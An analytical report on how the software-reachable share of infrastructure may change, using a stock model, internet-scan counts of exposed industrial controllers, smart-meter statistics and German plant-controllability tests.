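# Whether the software-reachable share of infrastructure will grow or shrink

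## What software-reachable means and how the share can rise or fall

Power grids, waterworks, banks, hospitals and railways depend on equipment that somebody has to watch and adjust. This used to require a person standing next to the equipment. Much of it now has a computer attached, and many of those computers are on a network, so a person or program can read a gauge or shut a valve from another building or country. Equipment is *software-reachable* when a person or program can read or operate it through a network interface with nobody physically present. The *reachable share* is the fraction of a sector's equipment, or of its functions, that is software-reachable. It is natural to count machines in a waterworks, but counting functions makes more sense in a bank, where the target is a payment or a ledger entry.

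Engineers use the term operational technology (OT) for the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes such as pumps, breakers and valves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes early OT as isolated systems that ran proprietary protocols on specialised hardware. Cheap, standard network equipment has been replacing that hardware, which makes remote access easy and removes much of the old isolation. Remote access benefits operators, largely by saving them journeys, and this encourages them to connect more systems. It also helps attackers, and the risk of attack encourages operators to connect fewer. Akoto's *How hackers attack municipal water systems* (2026) reports attempts to break into at least 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July 2026.

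### One pumping station in five conditions

Sewage flows downhill, so a town with a low-lying district needs a pumping station there. Sewage collects in a well, and when the level gets high enough, pumps lift it into a higher pipe that leads to the treatment works.

The simplest version of the station is hand-operated, meaning that someone has to be on site to change what it does. It may still run unattended. *Sewers, Lift Station* (2000), a fact sheet from the US Environmental Protection Agency, lists floats and electrodes among the devices that control the pumps according to the level in the well. It adds that stations usually don't need an operator continuously present and that crews typically inspect them once a week. None of this requires a computer, but someone has to drive to the station to check the level in the well or stop a pump.

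Suppose the town then fits a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches equipment on and off. A screen on the cabinet door shows the level and lets a worker change the settings. The station is now computerised, but an air gap separates it from every other network. The usual definition of an air gap requires that two systems have no physical connection and that people move any data between them by hand. People who write security rules for web certificates debated on a mailing list whether to add "or wirelessly" to this definition (Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*). The addition matters for a pumping station because a mobile modem can connect it without a cable. *Cybersecurity for Industrial Control Systems* (2014), from the French national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, lists removable media, maintenance workers' own machines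 and malicious insiders as ways into an air-gapped system.

Next, the town wants to hear about a blocked pump before sewage reaches somebody's basement, so it installs a data diode, a device that lets data pass in one direction only (NIST's term is "unidirectional gateway"). Levels and alarms flow out to the town's office, and no command can travel back through the diode. The station is now observable and, by the definition above, software-reachable, though for reading only. A utility that puts diodes on stations it used to command remotely therefore gives up a great deal of remote control without changing its reachable share. Reading and commanding need separate counts where the difference matters.

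Most utilities want to control remote sites as well as monitor them. In the arrangement NIST describes, a central control server requests data from each site at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new targets when an operator changes them. The traffic goes by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite, and the PLC on site controls the equipment from moment to moment. Authorised people, and any programs that hold accounts, can then operate the station over a network. Those programs may include AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks through software tools and accounts with little step-by-step direction. Networks vary in how strictly they check users. Zero trust, a design at the strict end, checks every user, device and request, including those already inside the network.

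The last condition is exposure, in which the PLC or its login page answers connections from anyone on the public internet, sometimes without anyone having intended it. *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with three other federal bodies, warns that attackers find such devices quickly with ordinary search tools and that many of the targets still have default or guessable passwords. A later CISA alert, covered in Water Online's *CISA Urges Water And Wastewater Systems Sector To Protect OT*, reports a significant increase in attacks on water-sector PLCs and urges owners to take exposed ones off the internet as soon as possible. Exposed equipment is a small and badly protected part of what is software-reachable, though it gets most of the attention.

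ANSSI's 2014 guide uses a five-step scale of connectivity, from a fully closed site to a system whose parts communicate over public infrastructure. Its typical example of the top step is water distribution. The scale does not correspond exactly to the one in this report. A station whose traffic crosses the internet inside an encrypted tunnel is on ANSSI's top step, but a stranger without credentials cannot operate it, so this report classes it as operable and not exposed.

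### Four quantities that move separately

People arguing about whether infrastructure is becoming more connected tend to confuse four things: the number of connected devices, the reachable share, the number of people and programs allowed in, and how much the service depends on the connection. If a town has 40 pumping stations and 20 are on a network, the reachable share is half.

If the town adds a flow meter and a camera to each of those 20 stations, it has many more connected devices, but the reachable share of stations stays at 50%. If it then absorbs a suburb with ten stations, two of them connected, the number of connected stations rises to 22 but the share falls to 44%. So the share can rise, stay flat or fall even as billions of new devices are connected.

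The number of people and programs allowed in can fall sharply without changing either figure. CISA advises utilities that need remote access to move it off the public internet and onto a private connection with strong login checks. A town that follows this advice goes from admitting anyone who can guess a password to admitting perhaps a dozen named staff. All of its connected stations remain reachable, though the change is easily mistaken for disconnection. The number can also rise without any new cable if the town gives accounts to the pump maker's technicians and to an AI agent. ANSSI's 2014 method already rated connectivity and users on separate scales. The user scale began with users who were all authorised, certified and monitored.

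Dependence is how much harm results when the link fails. ANSSI's *Cybersecurity of Industrial Control Systems* (2025), the successor to the 2014 guide, describes a fictional sewage network that is highly reachable but depends little on the link. The network serves about 100,000 people and has a remote control station and PLCs with local panels for pumping and treatment. Losing only the central monitoring site gets the lowest rating on all three of the guide's impact scales (human, environmental and economic), because the pumps and treatment units keep running without it. The harm is greater if a treatment unit breaks down at the same time and nobody sees the alarm.

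A town can deliberately keep itself in that position. NIST recommends designs that can step down from full automation to an emergency mode with more operator involvement, and then to fully manual running. The town could connect all 40 stations and drill its crews on the hand switches in the same year, raising the share while lowering dependence. It could also become more dependent without meaning to. Control Global's *Rural water utility closes the distances*, a trade-press account of one upgrade, describes operators who can see a fault developing at a site 30 miles away and know which tools to bring. The utility expects to save 25–30% of travel and troubleshooting time, but has not yet measured the savings. If a utility responds to such savings by letting crews go, its dependence rises, possibly years after the last station came online and with no change in the reachable share.

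### An illustrative stock model

The reachable share is a property of a stock of equipment, most of it installed years ago. A simple model helps in thinking about how fast it can change. **The numbers in it are invented, for illustration only.**

Let *s* be the reachable share. Each year a fraction *d* of all equipment reaches the end of its life and the owners replace it, and a fraction *p* of the replacements is reachable. Owners also connect some old equipment without replacing it, at a yearly rate *r*, and disconnect some reachable equipment, at a yearly rate *q*. Then:

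yearly change in *s* = *d*(*p* − *s*) + *r*(1 − *s*) − *qs*

The first term compares new equipment with the equipment it replaces. If the scrapped equipment is a fair sample of the stock, a fraction *s* of it was reachable, so replacement raises the share only when *p* is above *s*. The second term applies to the unconnected part of the stock, 1 − *s*, because only unconnected equipment can gain a connection. Disconnection applies only to the reachable part, and only lasting disconnection counts in *q*. A utility that can cut its links during an attack, keep pumping, and reconnect a week later has what engineers call isolation capability. This makes the utility less dependent on the network but does not change *s*.

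If *s* = 50%, *d* = 4%, *p* = 90% and *r* = 2%, replacement adds 4% × 40%, or 1.6 percentage points a year, and connecting old equipment adds 2% × 50%, or 1 point. Disconnection subtracts 50% × *q*, so the share shrinks only if *q* exceeds 5.2% a year. More than one in twenty connected stations would have to be taken off the network permanently each year.

Running the sum forward ten years, one year at a time, gives the following.

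| Case (*d* = 4%, starting share 50%) | *p* | *r* | *q* | Share after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection continues, nobody disconnects | 90% | 2% | 0 | about 70% |
| Connection continues against heavy disconnection | 90% | 2% | 10% | about 38% |
| Few replacements connected, old equipment left alone | 30% | 0 | 0 | about 43% |
| Few replacements connected, old equipment still gets links | 30% | 2% | 0 | about 52% |
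| Complete ban on new connections | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 33% |

The bottom three rows show how policy could affect the share. Cutting the connected fraction of replacements from 90% to 30% would drastically change what utilities buy, but even with no upgrades to old sites, it lowers the share by only seven points after a decade. If the same rule covers new equipment but not upgrades to old equipment, the share rises slightly. Even a complete ban on new connections, with full compliance, takes about 17 years to halve the share, because connected equipment that is already installed stays in place until it wears out. Disconnecting existing equipment works much faster, but it means paying people to remove working connections.

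How slowly a ban takes effect depends on *d* and on what one counts. A yearly replacement rate of 4% corresponds to a life of 25 years. NIST puts the lifetime of OT at 10 to 15 years "and sometimes longer", compared with three to five for office computing. ANSSI puts it at more than 10 years, sometimes 30 or 40. Lifetimes also vary widely among the parts of a single station. In MWRA's *Expected Useful Life of Capital Projects*, a planning table from the water authority that serves greater Boston, control systems last 10 years, pumps and electrical equipment 20, and buildings 40. EPA's *Taking Stock of Your Water System* (2022), a guide for very small systems, gives 5 years for computers, 7 for sensors, 10 for pumps and motor controls, 20 for switchgear and 35 for valves.

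A station's reachability depends on its controller and modem rather than its concrete, so 4% may well be too low a value for *d*. With *d* at 10%, a complete ban on new connections lowers the share to about 17% in ten years instead of 33%. But faster turnover also speeds up connection. With the original *p* and *r* and no disconnections, the share rises to about 80% instead of 70%. Controllers may not turn over that fast, however, because the American figures are planning assumptions and ANSSI describes industrial sites where successive generations of technology accumulate.

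The rate *r* deserves more attention than it usually gets. NIST observes that owners improve, expand or update existing OT far more often than they design new systems. *Modernizing Pump Stations Without Compromising Cybersecurity*, a Water Online article from the pump maker Xylem that is partly a sales pitch, describes how utilities can add remote monitoring one station at a time and keep the old machinery. Public money pays for some of this work. EPA (2024) counted 179 projects with "intelligent technologies", a label that covers remote monitoring, central control and automatic meter reading, that a federal-state loan fund for clean water supported between 2013 and 2023. About 46% of them served populations of 10,000 or fewer. The count shows that small towns are connecting equipment, but it can't give a value for *r* because it doesn't include how many sites were unconnected to begin with.

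The model leaves out a lot. It keeps its rates constant, but a bad attack might raise *q* for two years and then be forgotten. It also assumes that connected and unconnected equipment wear out at the same pace. The 5.2% threshold applies to a share of 50%. At 70%, with the other numbers unchanged, disconnecting 2% a year is enough to stop the rise, because there is less equipment left to connect and more to disconnect.

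### Which evidence bears on which number

Hardly anyone collects data on *p*, *r* or *q* directly, so estimates have to come from evidence gathered for other purposes. Internet scans are the most tempting source because they produce large, regular counts, but they detect only exposed equipment and provide no denominator for calculating a share. A falling count might mean that owners disconnected equipment, or that they moved the same PLCs behind a login, which leaves *s* unchanged.

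Figures on installed equipment give the closest estimate of *s*, provided they include unconnected units, and sales figures do the same for *p*. Surveys of operators can give a rough estimate of *s*, some idea of *r*, and information on who holds remote accounts. But respondents understand "remote access" in different ways and may not know about every modem on their own sites.

The best evidence on *q* is what people did under pressure. Histories of utilities and hospitals after major attacks show whether anyone disconnected and whether they had reconnected two years later. Countries that ordered whole sectors to separate their networks from the internet provide the same evidence on a much larger scale. Laws and official guidance formally limit *p* and *r*, and sometimes require *q*, but they don't show how far practice follows.

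Tests of manual operation measure dependence rather than any of the four rates, but they bear on *q* indirectly, because a utility that cannot run its pumps by hand or from a local panel will be reluctant to disconnect them. Deployments of AI agents mainly show how many programs have been given access. They could also raise *r* over time, if having an agent monitor 40 stations makes it worth connecting the 20 it cannot reach. Forecasts are not measurements, but an old forecast of disconnection whose date has passed shows how well its author judged *q*.

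## Counts of industrial equipment exposed to the internet

A few organisations continually scan the public internet and publish how many industrial devices respond. Their worldwide totals have been flat or slowly rising since about 2022, while counts of several specific products have fallen, in one case by almost half. Both trends cover only equipment that responds to these scans, so drawing conclusions from them about the software-reachable share requires care.

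### How a scan identifies industrial equipment

Rodda and Mavroudis (2025), in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, counted 68,243 exposed devices worldwide using Shodan, a commercial search engine for internet-connected machines. Shodan scans a broad range of internet addresses and tries multiple ports at each one. Ports are the numbered channels on which a computer accepts different kinds of traffic. Shodan stores any reply it receives, which engineers call a banner.

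The next step is to recognise which replies come from industrial equipment. This equipment uses its own protocols, such as Modbus (common in energy, factories and buildings), BACnet (building controls) and EtherNet/IP (used by Rockwell Automation, an American manufacturer, and others). Each protocol has a usual port and a characteristic reply, and some replies include the device's maker, model and software version. Rodda and Mavroudis wrote a separate query for each of 15 protocols. They note that this method misses devices on unusual ports and devices whose replies contain nothing distinctive.

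An address that answers on an industrial port is not necessarily industrial equipment. In *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, an analysis for the security company Flare, Cheek (2026) found 62,060 US addresses answering on the EtherNet/IP port. Only about 1,950 of them had any product label in Shodan. The rest included web proxies, home routers and a webcam.

Some of the apparent controllers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers and study them. Shodan tags the ones that match known decoy software. Rodda and Mavroudis treat the number of tags as a lower bound, since a good imitation will escape detection.

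Last, anyone counting has to deal with duplicates. A site with five modems has five addresses, and a device looks like two when its provider gives it a new address. There is no standard rule for handling this. Some published figures are counts of addresses on one day, others are counts over a month, and hardly any are counts of sites.

### Worldwide totals

Four sets of figures cover industrial equipment in general. Kopriva's *It appears that the number of industrial devices accessible from the internet* (2024), a post for the SANS Internet Storm Center, compares several scanners' counts from April 2024 with counts from May 2021. Two reports use a monthly series from the security-ratings company Bitsight. Umbelino's *180,000 ICS/OT Devices and Counting* shows a 12% rise to about 180,000 during 2024, which implies a starting point of about 160,000. Umbelino's *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*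 (2026) continues the series through 2025. *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), by the scanning company Censys, gives the company's own totals.

| Date | Source | What the source counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Kopriva | Industrial devices on Censys and on Shodan | 74,200 and 80,800 |
| April 2024 | Kopriva | The same, with Censys limited to common industrial protocols | 106,200 and 111,100 |
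| 2024 | Umbelino | Unique addresses per month, 13 protocols | about 160,000 rising to 180,000 |
| 2025 | Umbelino | The same | peak in January, then about 170,000 |
| Published 2025 | Rodda and Mavroudis | Devices on Shodan, 15 protocols | 68,243 |
| 2024 and early 2026 | Censys | Hosts running industrial services and tooling | about 129,000 and 134,000 |

Figures in the table can be compared only within a row or between rows from the same series. Kopriva used Shodan's own label for industrial systems, while Rodda and Mavroudis used 15 hand-written Shodan queries, so the 39% drop between their figures, about a year apart, can't be read as a fall in exposure. The choice of definition can produce an even larger gap. On the same day, Censys's broadest label returned 237,200 devices and its common industrial protocols returned 106,200.

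Even comparisons within a series are less reliable than they look. Kopriva attributes most of the increase of about 30,000 since 2021 to Modbus, but counts of Modbus devices differ widely between scanners. In April 2024 Censys found 54,770, Shodan 33,036 and the non-profit Shadowserver about 6,300. Shodan's total also jumped soon after May 2021 and then stayed around 100,000. A burst of new installations could explain this pattern, but so could a change in how Shodan scans.

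Censys's count grew by about 5,000 hosts in two years, which is not much more than a single correction to its figures. eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* reported the early 2026 count as approximately 138,000. In a note dated 27 August, Censys (2026) said it had removed some hosts that were probably not real industrial devices, which lowered the count to 134,000.

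Bitsight's later figures undercut one forecast of growth. In September 2025, Umbelino warned that the count might reach 200,000 in less than a year. According to the later figures, the count had peaked that January and had fallen to about 170,000 by the time of the warning. A wider set of 15 protocols gave a count of around 180,000 in 2025, but this doesn't mean the 13-protocol count recovered.

The totals are therefore roughly flat, with a slight rise in Censys's counts, but the trend differs greatly by region. Censys puts Europe's share at 36.5% in 2024 and 32% in early 2026. Applied to the totals, those percentages imply that exposed hosts fell from about 47,000 to about 43,000 in Europe and rose from about 82,000 to 91,000 in the rest of the world. France, Italy and Belgium account for about 85% of the decline in Europe's share. Censys mentions European security law as one possible factor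 but does not claim that it caused the decline.

### Mobile modems and missing owners

Roughly 70% of the hosts in Censys's total are on consumer and mobile networks, and that share has barely changed in two and a half years. Most exposed Rockwell controllers are also on such networks. The network-security company Forescout (2026) found that over 70% of the exposed US units were on the networks of large mobile carriers. Censys's *CISA Alert* (2026) reports that three American carriers account for 59% of exposed Rockwell hosts worldwide.

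A modem is often the only practical way to connect a pump house or a well in a field. In the stock model, these modems seem to reflect *r*, the rate at which owners connect old equipment, although a scan can't show the installation date.

The modems also make exposure hard to fix. The registration record for a mobile address usually names the carrier, which has no authority over the pump's settings, so researchers who find the device may have nobody to warn. The owner may not know about the modem, since CISA has cautioned that contractors install modems that are never added to a utility's inventory.

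### Why counts of the same controllers disagree

Cheek's analysis followed the attacks on Minnesota water systems in July 2026, when several companies quickly published counts of exposed Rockwell controllers. Censys reported 2,945 US hosts on 30 July, down from 3,891 on 7 April. Flare found 1,610 using Shodan over the same weeks, or 1,512 after cleaning the data.

Much of the gap between Censys and Flare seems to come from the choice of search term. Cheek searched Shodan for a product description and attributed the difference to both scanner coverage and how each engine labels replies. Forescout searched Shodan for the manufacturer's name on 3 August and found 2,844 US devices, within 4% of the Censys count. Shodan therefore apparently had most of the hosts, and labelling explains most of the shortfall in Cheek's search.

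Cheek then shows that the number of hosts is a poor measure of the number of installations. In a sample of 434 US hosts, many had neighbouring addresses on the same carrier and gave near-identical replies, as several devices at one site would. Merging these neighbours left 285 groups. One group had 19 addresses, which would appear as 19 exposures in a published count. Applying the same ratio to Censys's 2,945 hosts gives roughly 1,900 installations. This correction is rough because the sample wasn't random and the merging rule could combine two unrelated customers or split one large site.

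Many of the hosts are modems or decoys rather than controllers. Of the 4,131 Rockwell hosts in Censys's data, 1,503 ran the management software of two makes of mobile modem, presumably with the controller behind the modem. Decoys inflated the overall count less, but they greatly inflated the counts for particular models. Cheek found 42 supposed controllers with the same made-up serial number, all on rented cloud servers. Removing decoys reduced the count for one Rockwell product line by more than a third.

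Other errors make the counts too low. Some older controllers from Rockwell's Allen-Bradley brand use a protocol that predates EtherNet/IP. A separate search found 41 of them in the US, and 34 of those were missing from the EtherNet/IP data.

The length of the collection period matters more. A single collection returned 1,512 hosts, but a month of collection returned 2,810. Umbelino warns that industrial devices often change address, which would inflate a monthly count. Cheek tested this by tracking serial numbers and found that only 28 of 2,623 devices appeared at more than one address. The rest of the difference seems to come from devices whose connections drop and return. If that holds for other equipment, it would partly explain why Bitsight's monthly totals are so much higher than the others.

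Cheek estimates with moderate confidence that 1,600 to 2,100 distinct US installations are reachable at any given moment. The fall from 3,891 to 2,945 could be due to owners removing controllers, links being temporarily down, or a change in Censys's coverage, and two snapshots are not enough to tell which. WaterISAC's *Why Every Published Count of Exposed Rockwell PLCs Differs* (2026), a notice from the water sector's information-sharing body, concludes that utilities should check their own addresses instead of relying on anyone's scan.

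### Falls in particular products

Forescout's Shodan counts of Rockwell controllers help with the problem of snapshots because they cover a longer period. They fell 47%, from 7,814 in March 2020 to 4,169 in June 2026. Comparing the highest and lowest points in the series exaggerates the decline, but modems that connect intermittently are unlikely to explain a fall that large over six years. The cause is less clear. Rockwell repeatedly told customers to take controllers off the internet, and it also discontinued one of the exposed models, the MicroLogix 1100, in 2022. A plant that replaced its old controller with another manufacturer's would drop out of the series even if the new one was also exposed to the internet.

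Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* (2026) covers four product types that Iranian hackers had attacked or shown an interest in. All four were less exposed in March 2026 than in June 2025:

| Product | June 2025 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitronics controllers | 1,697 | 1,649 | −2.8% |
| Orpak fuel-station software | 123 | 85 | −30.9% |
| Red Lion controllers and screens | 2,639 | 2,303 | −12.7% |
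| Tridium Niagara building controls | 43,167 | 40,200 | −6.9% |

A nine-month decline is weak evidence of a trend. Three of the four products had become more exposed in the first half of 2025, and the largest percentage fall amounts to only 38 machines. The count for Niagara also rose to over 62,000 in September 2025 and then fell back, which Censys couldn't explain. A comparison ending in September would have shown a huge increase.

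Israel's Unitronics controllers are more informative, because the number exposed to the internet fell and then recovered. It began falling in May 2025, as concern about Iranian attacks grew, and was lowest in late August and September. It then rose steadily to 12% above its June 2025 level by March 2026. Censys makes no causal claim. If owners were responding to the threat, they reconnected their controllers when it eased, so this would be a temporary disconnection, which doesn't count towards *q*.

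### Counts after the attacks of 2026

These counts do not yet show that the summer's attacks on water systems led operators to take controllers offline. Forescout counted 4,407 on 3 August, a week after the attacks began, which was 238 more than in June. Censys's worldwide count fell from 5,219, reported in April in *Censys finds 5,219 devices exposed to attacks by Iranian APTs* (Paganini, 2026), to 4,148 on 30 July. Because the attacks had begun only days earlier, most of that fall probably came before them. The attackers also knocked some controllers offline by changing their addresses, and a scanner would record this as a drop in exposure.

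Later publications don't settle the matter. The full annual report that Censys (2026) released on 14 October repeats the figure of roughly 134,000 hosts, but that is an average from early in the year. Geller (2026), in *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow*, reported the study's broader finding that hacking campaigns and announcements of security flaws had done little to reduce exposure.

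The response to a different attack, in France, was much clearer. On the night of 11 October, intruders put refrigeration controllers at around 700 supermarkets into defrost mode. IntelFusions' *Over 5,000 fridge systems still exposed after store attacks* (2026) reports Unit 42's counts of exposed French devices from the manufacturers named in an official alert. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found 1,853 in the first half of October, 558 in the second half and 316 in the first six days of November. The first two periods are almost equally long, so their length does not explain the 70% drop between them. The shorter third period may explain part of the later drop, because a shorter window catches fewer intermittent devices. Lake's *European Refrigeration Controller Exposure* (2026) also tracked a decline, using Censys data.

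The absolute numbers are less reliable. *12,976 Refrigeration Controls Found Exposed Online in 99 Countries* (Ahmed, 2026) reported Forescout's October count, while Unit 42 found just over 5,000 devices from the named manufacturers in early November. *Supermarket refrigeration cyberattacks* (Bitsight, 2026) warns of inflated counts and decoys in this category. Still, the French count fell far and fast enough that the drop must reflect a real change.

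### Are operators disconnecting?

The count of exposed equipment can fall while the software-reachable share rises, because a controller moved behind a private connection disappears from the scan but stays software-reachable. Take the town with 40 pumping stations, 20 of them on a network, and suppose that four of the 20 respond to anyone on the internet. If the town moves those four onto a private mobile network and connects six more stations the same way, the scanner's count falls from four to zero while the reachable share rises from 50% to 65%.

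Much of the standard advice hides devices from scans while leaving them reachable by software. Forescout recommends moving modems to a carrier's private network or an encrypted tunnel, and Cheek notes that outside scans cannot detect devices on such private networks. Umbelino describes newer controllers that can push their data directly to a cloud platform. Because these controllers open the connection themselves, they do not need to accept incoming connections from the internet. Doriane (2026) explains in *Refrigeration as Critical Infrastructure* that shops can manage the Danfoss controllers hit in France through a web page on their own systems or through a service that Danfoss hosts. If a supermarket took its own page offline but kept using the Danfoss service, it would disappear from a scan for such pages, but its freezers would be as software-reachable as before.

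Scans for industrial protocols can also miss exposed equipment. Austin, a researcher at Censys, points out that operators' control screens often run over ordinary web or remote-desktop protocols instead. Censys' *Turning Off the (Information) Flow* describes a search for such screens that found nearly 400 for US water facilities online in October 2024. Anyone with a browser could operate 40 of them. After Censys told the EPA and the software's vendor, the number that strangers could view or operate fell from over 300 to fewer than 20 by May 2025, according to SecurityWeek.

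The count covers screens that open without a login, so a utility could leave it by adding a password or by unplugging the modem. The drop therefore does not by itself show mass disconnection. Cybersecurity Dive likewise reported that utilities had secured their systems, which is a weaker claim than that they had taken them off the network.

Some owners surely disconnected their equipment, especially in France in October. Unit 42 doesn't attribute the fall there to any particular cause. The French and American water cases suggest that exposure drops quickly when a warning reaches the people responsible. Most exposed equipment sits on networks where nobody can identify those people, which may be why the worldwide total barely changes.

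The number of controllers in Forescout's series fell 47% over six and a quarter years, or just under 10% a year. The generous assumption here is that every missing controller is permanently offline. In the illustrative stock model, a software-reachable share of 50% shrinks only if owners disconnect more than 5.2% of *all* reachable equipment each year. Removing exposed equipment at Forescout's rate would achieve that only if it made up more than half of all reachable equipment. The true removal rate was higher than the net fall, because new controllers also came online during those years, but even at 20% a year, exposed equipment would have to make up over a quarter of the reachable stock.

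Internet scans can't measure the software-reachable share of infrastructure because they don't count the total number of devices. Umbelino looked for a national total of industrial devices, found nothing suitable and divided by industrial energy use instead. On that measure, Portugal, with 1,100 exposed addresses, ranks worse than the United Kingdom, with 2,600. This is a reasonable way to compare countries' carelessness, but it leaves out the properly connected pumps and breakers that would have to go offline for the reachable share to fall.

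## Installed equipment, robots and the savings from remote operation

American utilities report both their smart electricity meters and their total electricity meters to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), so the share that is smart can be calculated. Internet scans don't provide the total needed to calculate such a share. *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), compiles the utilities' data and finds that 76.8% of American meters were smart at the end of 2023, up from 4.7% in 2007.

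### Smart meters

| End of year | Smart meters (millions) | All meters (millions) | Smart share | Other meters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 58.5 | 144.3 | 40.5% | 85.8 |
| 2018 | 86.8 | 154.1 | 56.4% | 67.3 |
| 2020 | 103.1 | 159.7 | 64.6% | 56.6 |
| 2022 | 119.3 | 165.0 | 72.3% | 45.7 |
| 2023 | 128.4 | 167.2 | 76.8% | 38.8 |

The last column, calculated by subtraction from FERC's figures, shows that the number of older meters fell by 4.9 million in 2019 and by 6.9 million in 2023. The rollout was therefore still speeding up when less than a quarter of meters remained to be converted.

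The share of meters that are smart has probably kept rising since. *Electric Cooperatives Continue to Lead Industry AMI Deployment* (2026), from NRECA, the association of rural electric cooperatives, uses EIA data for 2024 to put the share at 87% for cooperatives and 83% for the rest of the industry. (AMI, or advanced metering infrastructure, means smart meters and the networks behind them.) Those figures would imply a national gain of at least six points in one year. The largest annual gain since 2014 had been about five, so differences in counting may explain some of the increase. But the market researcher Berg Insight has a similar figure for North America, 82% in the same year, cited in Rogerson (2025), *US smart meter penetration to top 90% by 2030*.

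Smart-meter adoption varies widely by region. In FERC's data, it is 90.1% in Texas and its neighbours and 25.4% in New England, although the same meters are on sale in both places. EIA's *Nearly half of all U.S. electricity customers have smart meters*, written when the national share was 47%, links such differences to state rules and to whether regulators let utilities recover the cost from customers.

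Europe is similarly divided. *European retail markets for electricity and gas* (2026), from ACER, the EU's agency of energy regulators, finds that 66% of monitored customers have a smart meter. ACER puts most member states above 80% and several below 20%. Jones (2024) reported in *Europe’s regulators call to accelerate smart meters rollout* that ten member states were below 30%, and ACER's *Rewarding flexibility* (2025) found that the number had fallen to six a year later.

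Some installed smart meters can't be reached remotely. According to *Smart Meter Statistics in Great Britain* (2026), from the government's energy department, DESNZ, 71% of gas and electricity meters in homes and small businesses were smart or advanced at the end of 2025, but only 65% were working as such. Roughly one in ten of the installed devices therefore lacked a working connection. Citizens Advice (2026), a consumer charity, reports that 36% of people with smart meters regularly have to send their supplier readings by hand. The two figures are compatible because many homes have separate gas and electricity meters, and one faulty meter is enough to put a household in the 36%.

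These statistics mostly measure remote reading. The American definition of a smart meter requires it to record use at least hourly and deliver the data at least daily, which a meter can do without accepting commands. The definition also excludes older meters that transmit billing data one way, to a network or a passing van. So 76.8% probably understates the share of meters that a utility can read remotely and overstates the share that it can command.

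Many smart meters contain a switch that lets the utility cut off a customer's supply remotely, but FERC's figures don't count these meters separately. *AMI 2.0* (2026), a technology profile from Idaho National Laboratory, describes newer metering systems with several sensors and control devices, which can help a utility coordinate solar panels and batteries on customers' premises.

Official numbers are much poorer for the equipment that matters most in an attack. EIA publishes no data on water meters, gas meters or pumping stations. The EPA counts federally supported water projects but gives no total from which to calculate a share. Substations have the same problem, because an equipment maker can count the remote-control units it sold without knowing how many substations have none. A meter share near 80% can't be used as an estimate for water equipment or substations, because utilities had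 an unusually strong reason to connect meters, since somebody has to visit each unconnected one to read it.

### Solar, wind and batteries under command

A law passed in early 2025 requires German grid operators to test every year whether they can control the power plants connected to their networks. *Strom im Überfluss* (2026), a briefing from TransnetBW, one of the country's four transmission operators, gives the first national results as shares of installed capacity.

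| Plant size | Solar | Wind | Storage | Conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kW to 1 MW | 60% | 73% | 20% | 35% |
| 1 to 10 MW | 82% | 86% | 27% | 37% |
| Over 10 MW | 79% | 100% | 77% | 81% |
| All sizes tested | 73% | 86% | 74% | 77% |

The storage column shows that operators could control 74% of tested storage capacity overall, but only 20% in the smallest class and 27% in the middle one. A few very large installations account for most of the capacity, so the share would be much lower if it were measured by number of installations instead of megawatts.

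The test excluded plants below 100 kW, which include nearly all household rooftop systems. TransnetBW writes that many of the smaller solar systems have no control equipment that a grid operator could use, so the true figure for all solar capacity is presumably below 73%. The 2026 test extends to many smaller plants, and its report was due on 30 November under the transmission operators' *Guidelines Controllability Check*. If the headline share falls, it will be because the test covers more plants, not because plants have been disconnected.

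About a quarter of the plants that the law required to be remotely controllable turned out not to be. TransnetBW wants the authorities to apply the available penalties. In a joint statement, Amprion and the other three transmission operators call reliable control by grid operators and power traders indispensable (Amprion, 2026).

The test also measures only the grid operator's access. A solar park that doesn't respond to the operator's signal may still respond to commands from its owner, its trader or the manufacturer of its inverters (the devices that convert solar power for the grid). The German percentages are therefore the minimum share of tested capacity that somebody can control over a network. Limits on foreign companies' access to such equipment change who can send commands but don't remove the connection.

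### Where the savings come from

The oldest reason to connect equipment is to avoid travelling to it. NRECA attributes electric cooperatives' early start with remote meter reading to their thinly populated territories, where reading a meter meant a long drive. The cooperatives first adopted one-way meters, then replaced them with two-way ones. Smart meters rose from 48% of their meters in 2013 to 87% in 2024.

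A link also speeds up repairs and lets one person watch more sites, which matters where skilled operators are scarce. The labour savings are easy to overstate, because a utility saves wages only if it employs fewer people or avoids hiring. A crew that makes fewer routine visits often does more maintenance instead, which is valuable but doesn't lower the wage bill.

In the power sector, being able to change output or consumption at short notice can be worth more than the travel saved. When the wholesale price is −€100 per megawatt-hour, a 5 MW solar park running for three hours costs the seller of its power €1,500. A remote command can stop that loss within minutes, while technicians could not drive to thousands of plants in time. German transmission operators sell the output of many subsidised plants. According to TransnetBW, since 2025 they have been allowed to hold back power from controllable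 plants, and turn those plants down in steps, when the day-ahead price falls below −€100.

Bottlenecks in the network create a second demand for control, because operators must turn plants down on one side of a congested line and turn others up on the other side. The German government told the Bundestag that managing such bottlenecks cost about €3.1 billion in one year. Remote control could save at most part of that, since operators have to pay for much of the rebalancing however they send the instructions.

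Electricity customers can also change their use in return for a payment or in response to prices, which is called demand response. FERC counts 33,272 MW of it in the organised American wholesale markets in 2024, enough to meet about 6.5% of peak demand. Automatic controls make some of these changes, while others start with a phone call to a factory.

Most of the published savings are forecasts or models. ACER calculates that households could have saved an average of 20%, or about €120, in 2025 by moving to contracts with changing prices and shifting their consumption to cheaper hours. That saving depends on people shifting their consumption, and only 7% of EU households have such a contract. The savings of the rural water utility in Control Global's account were also only expected.

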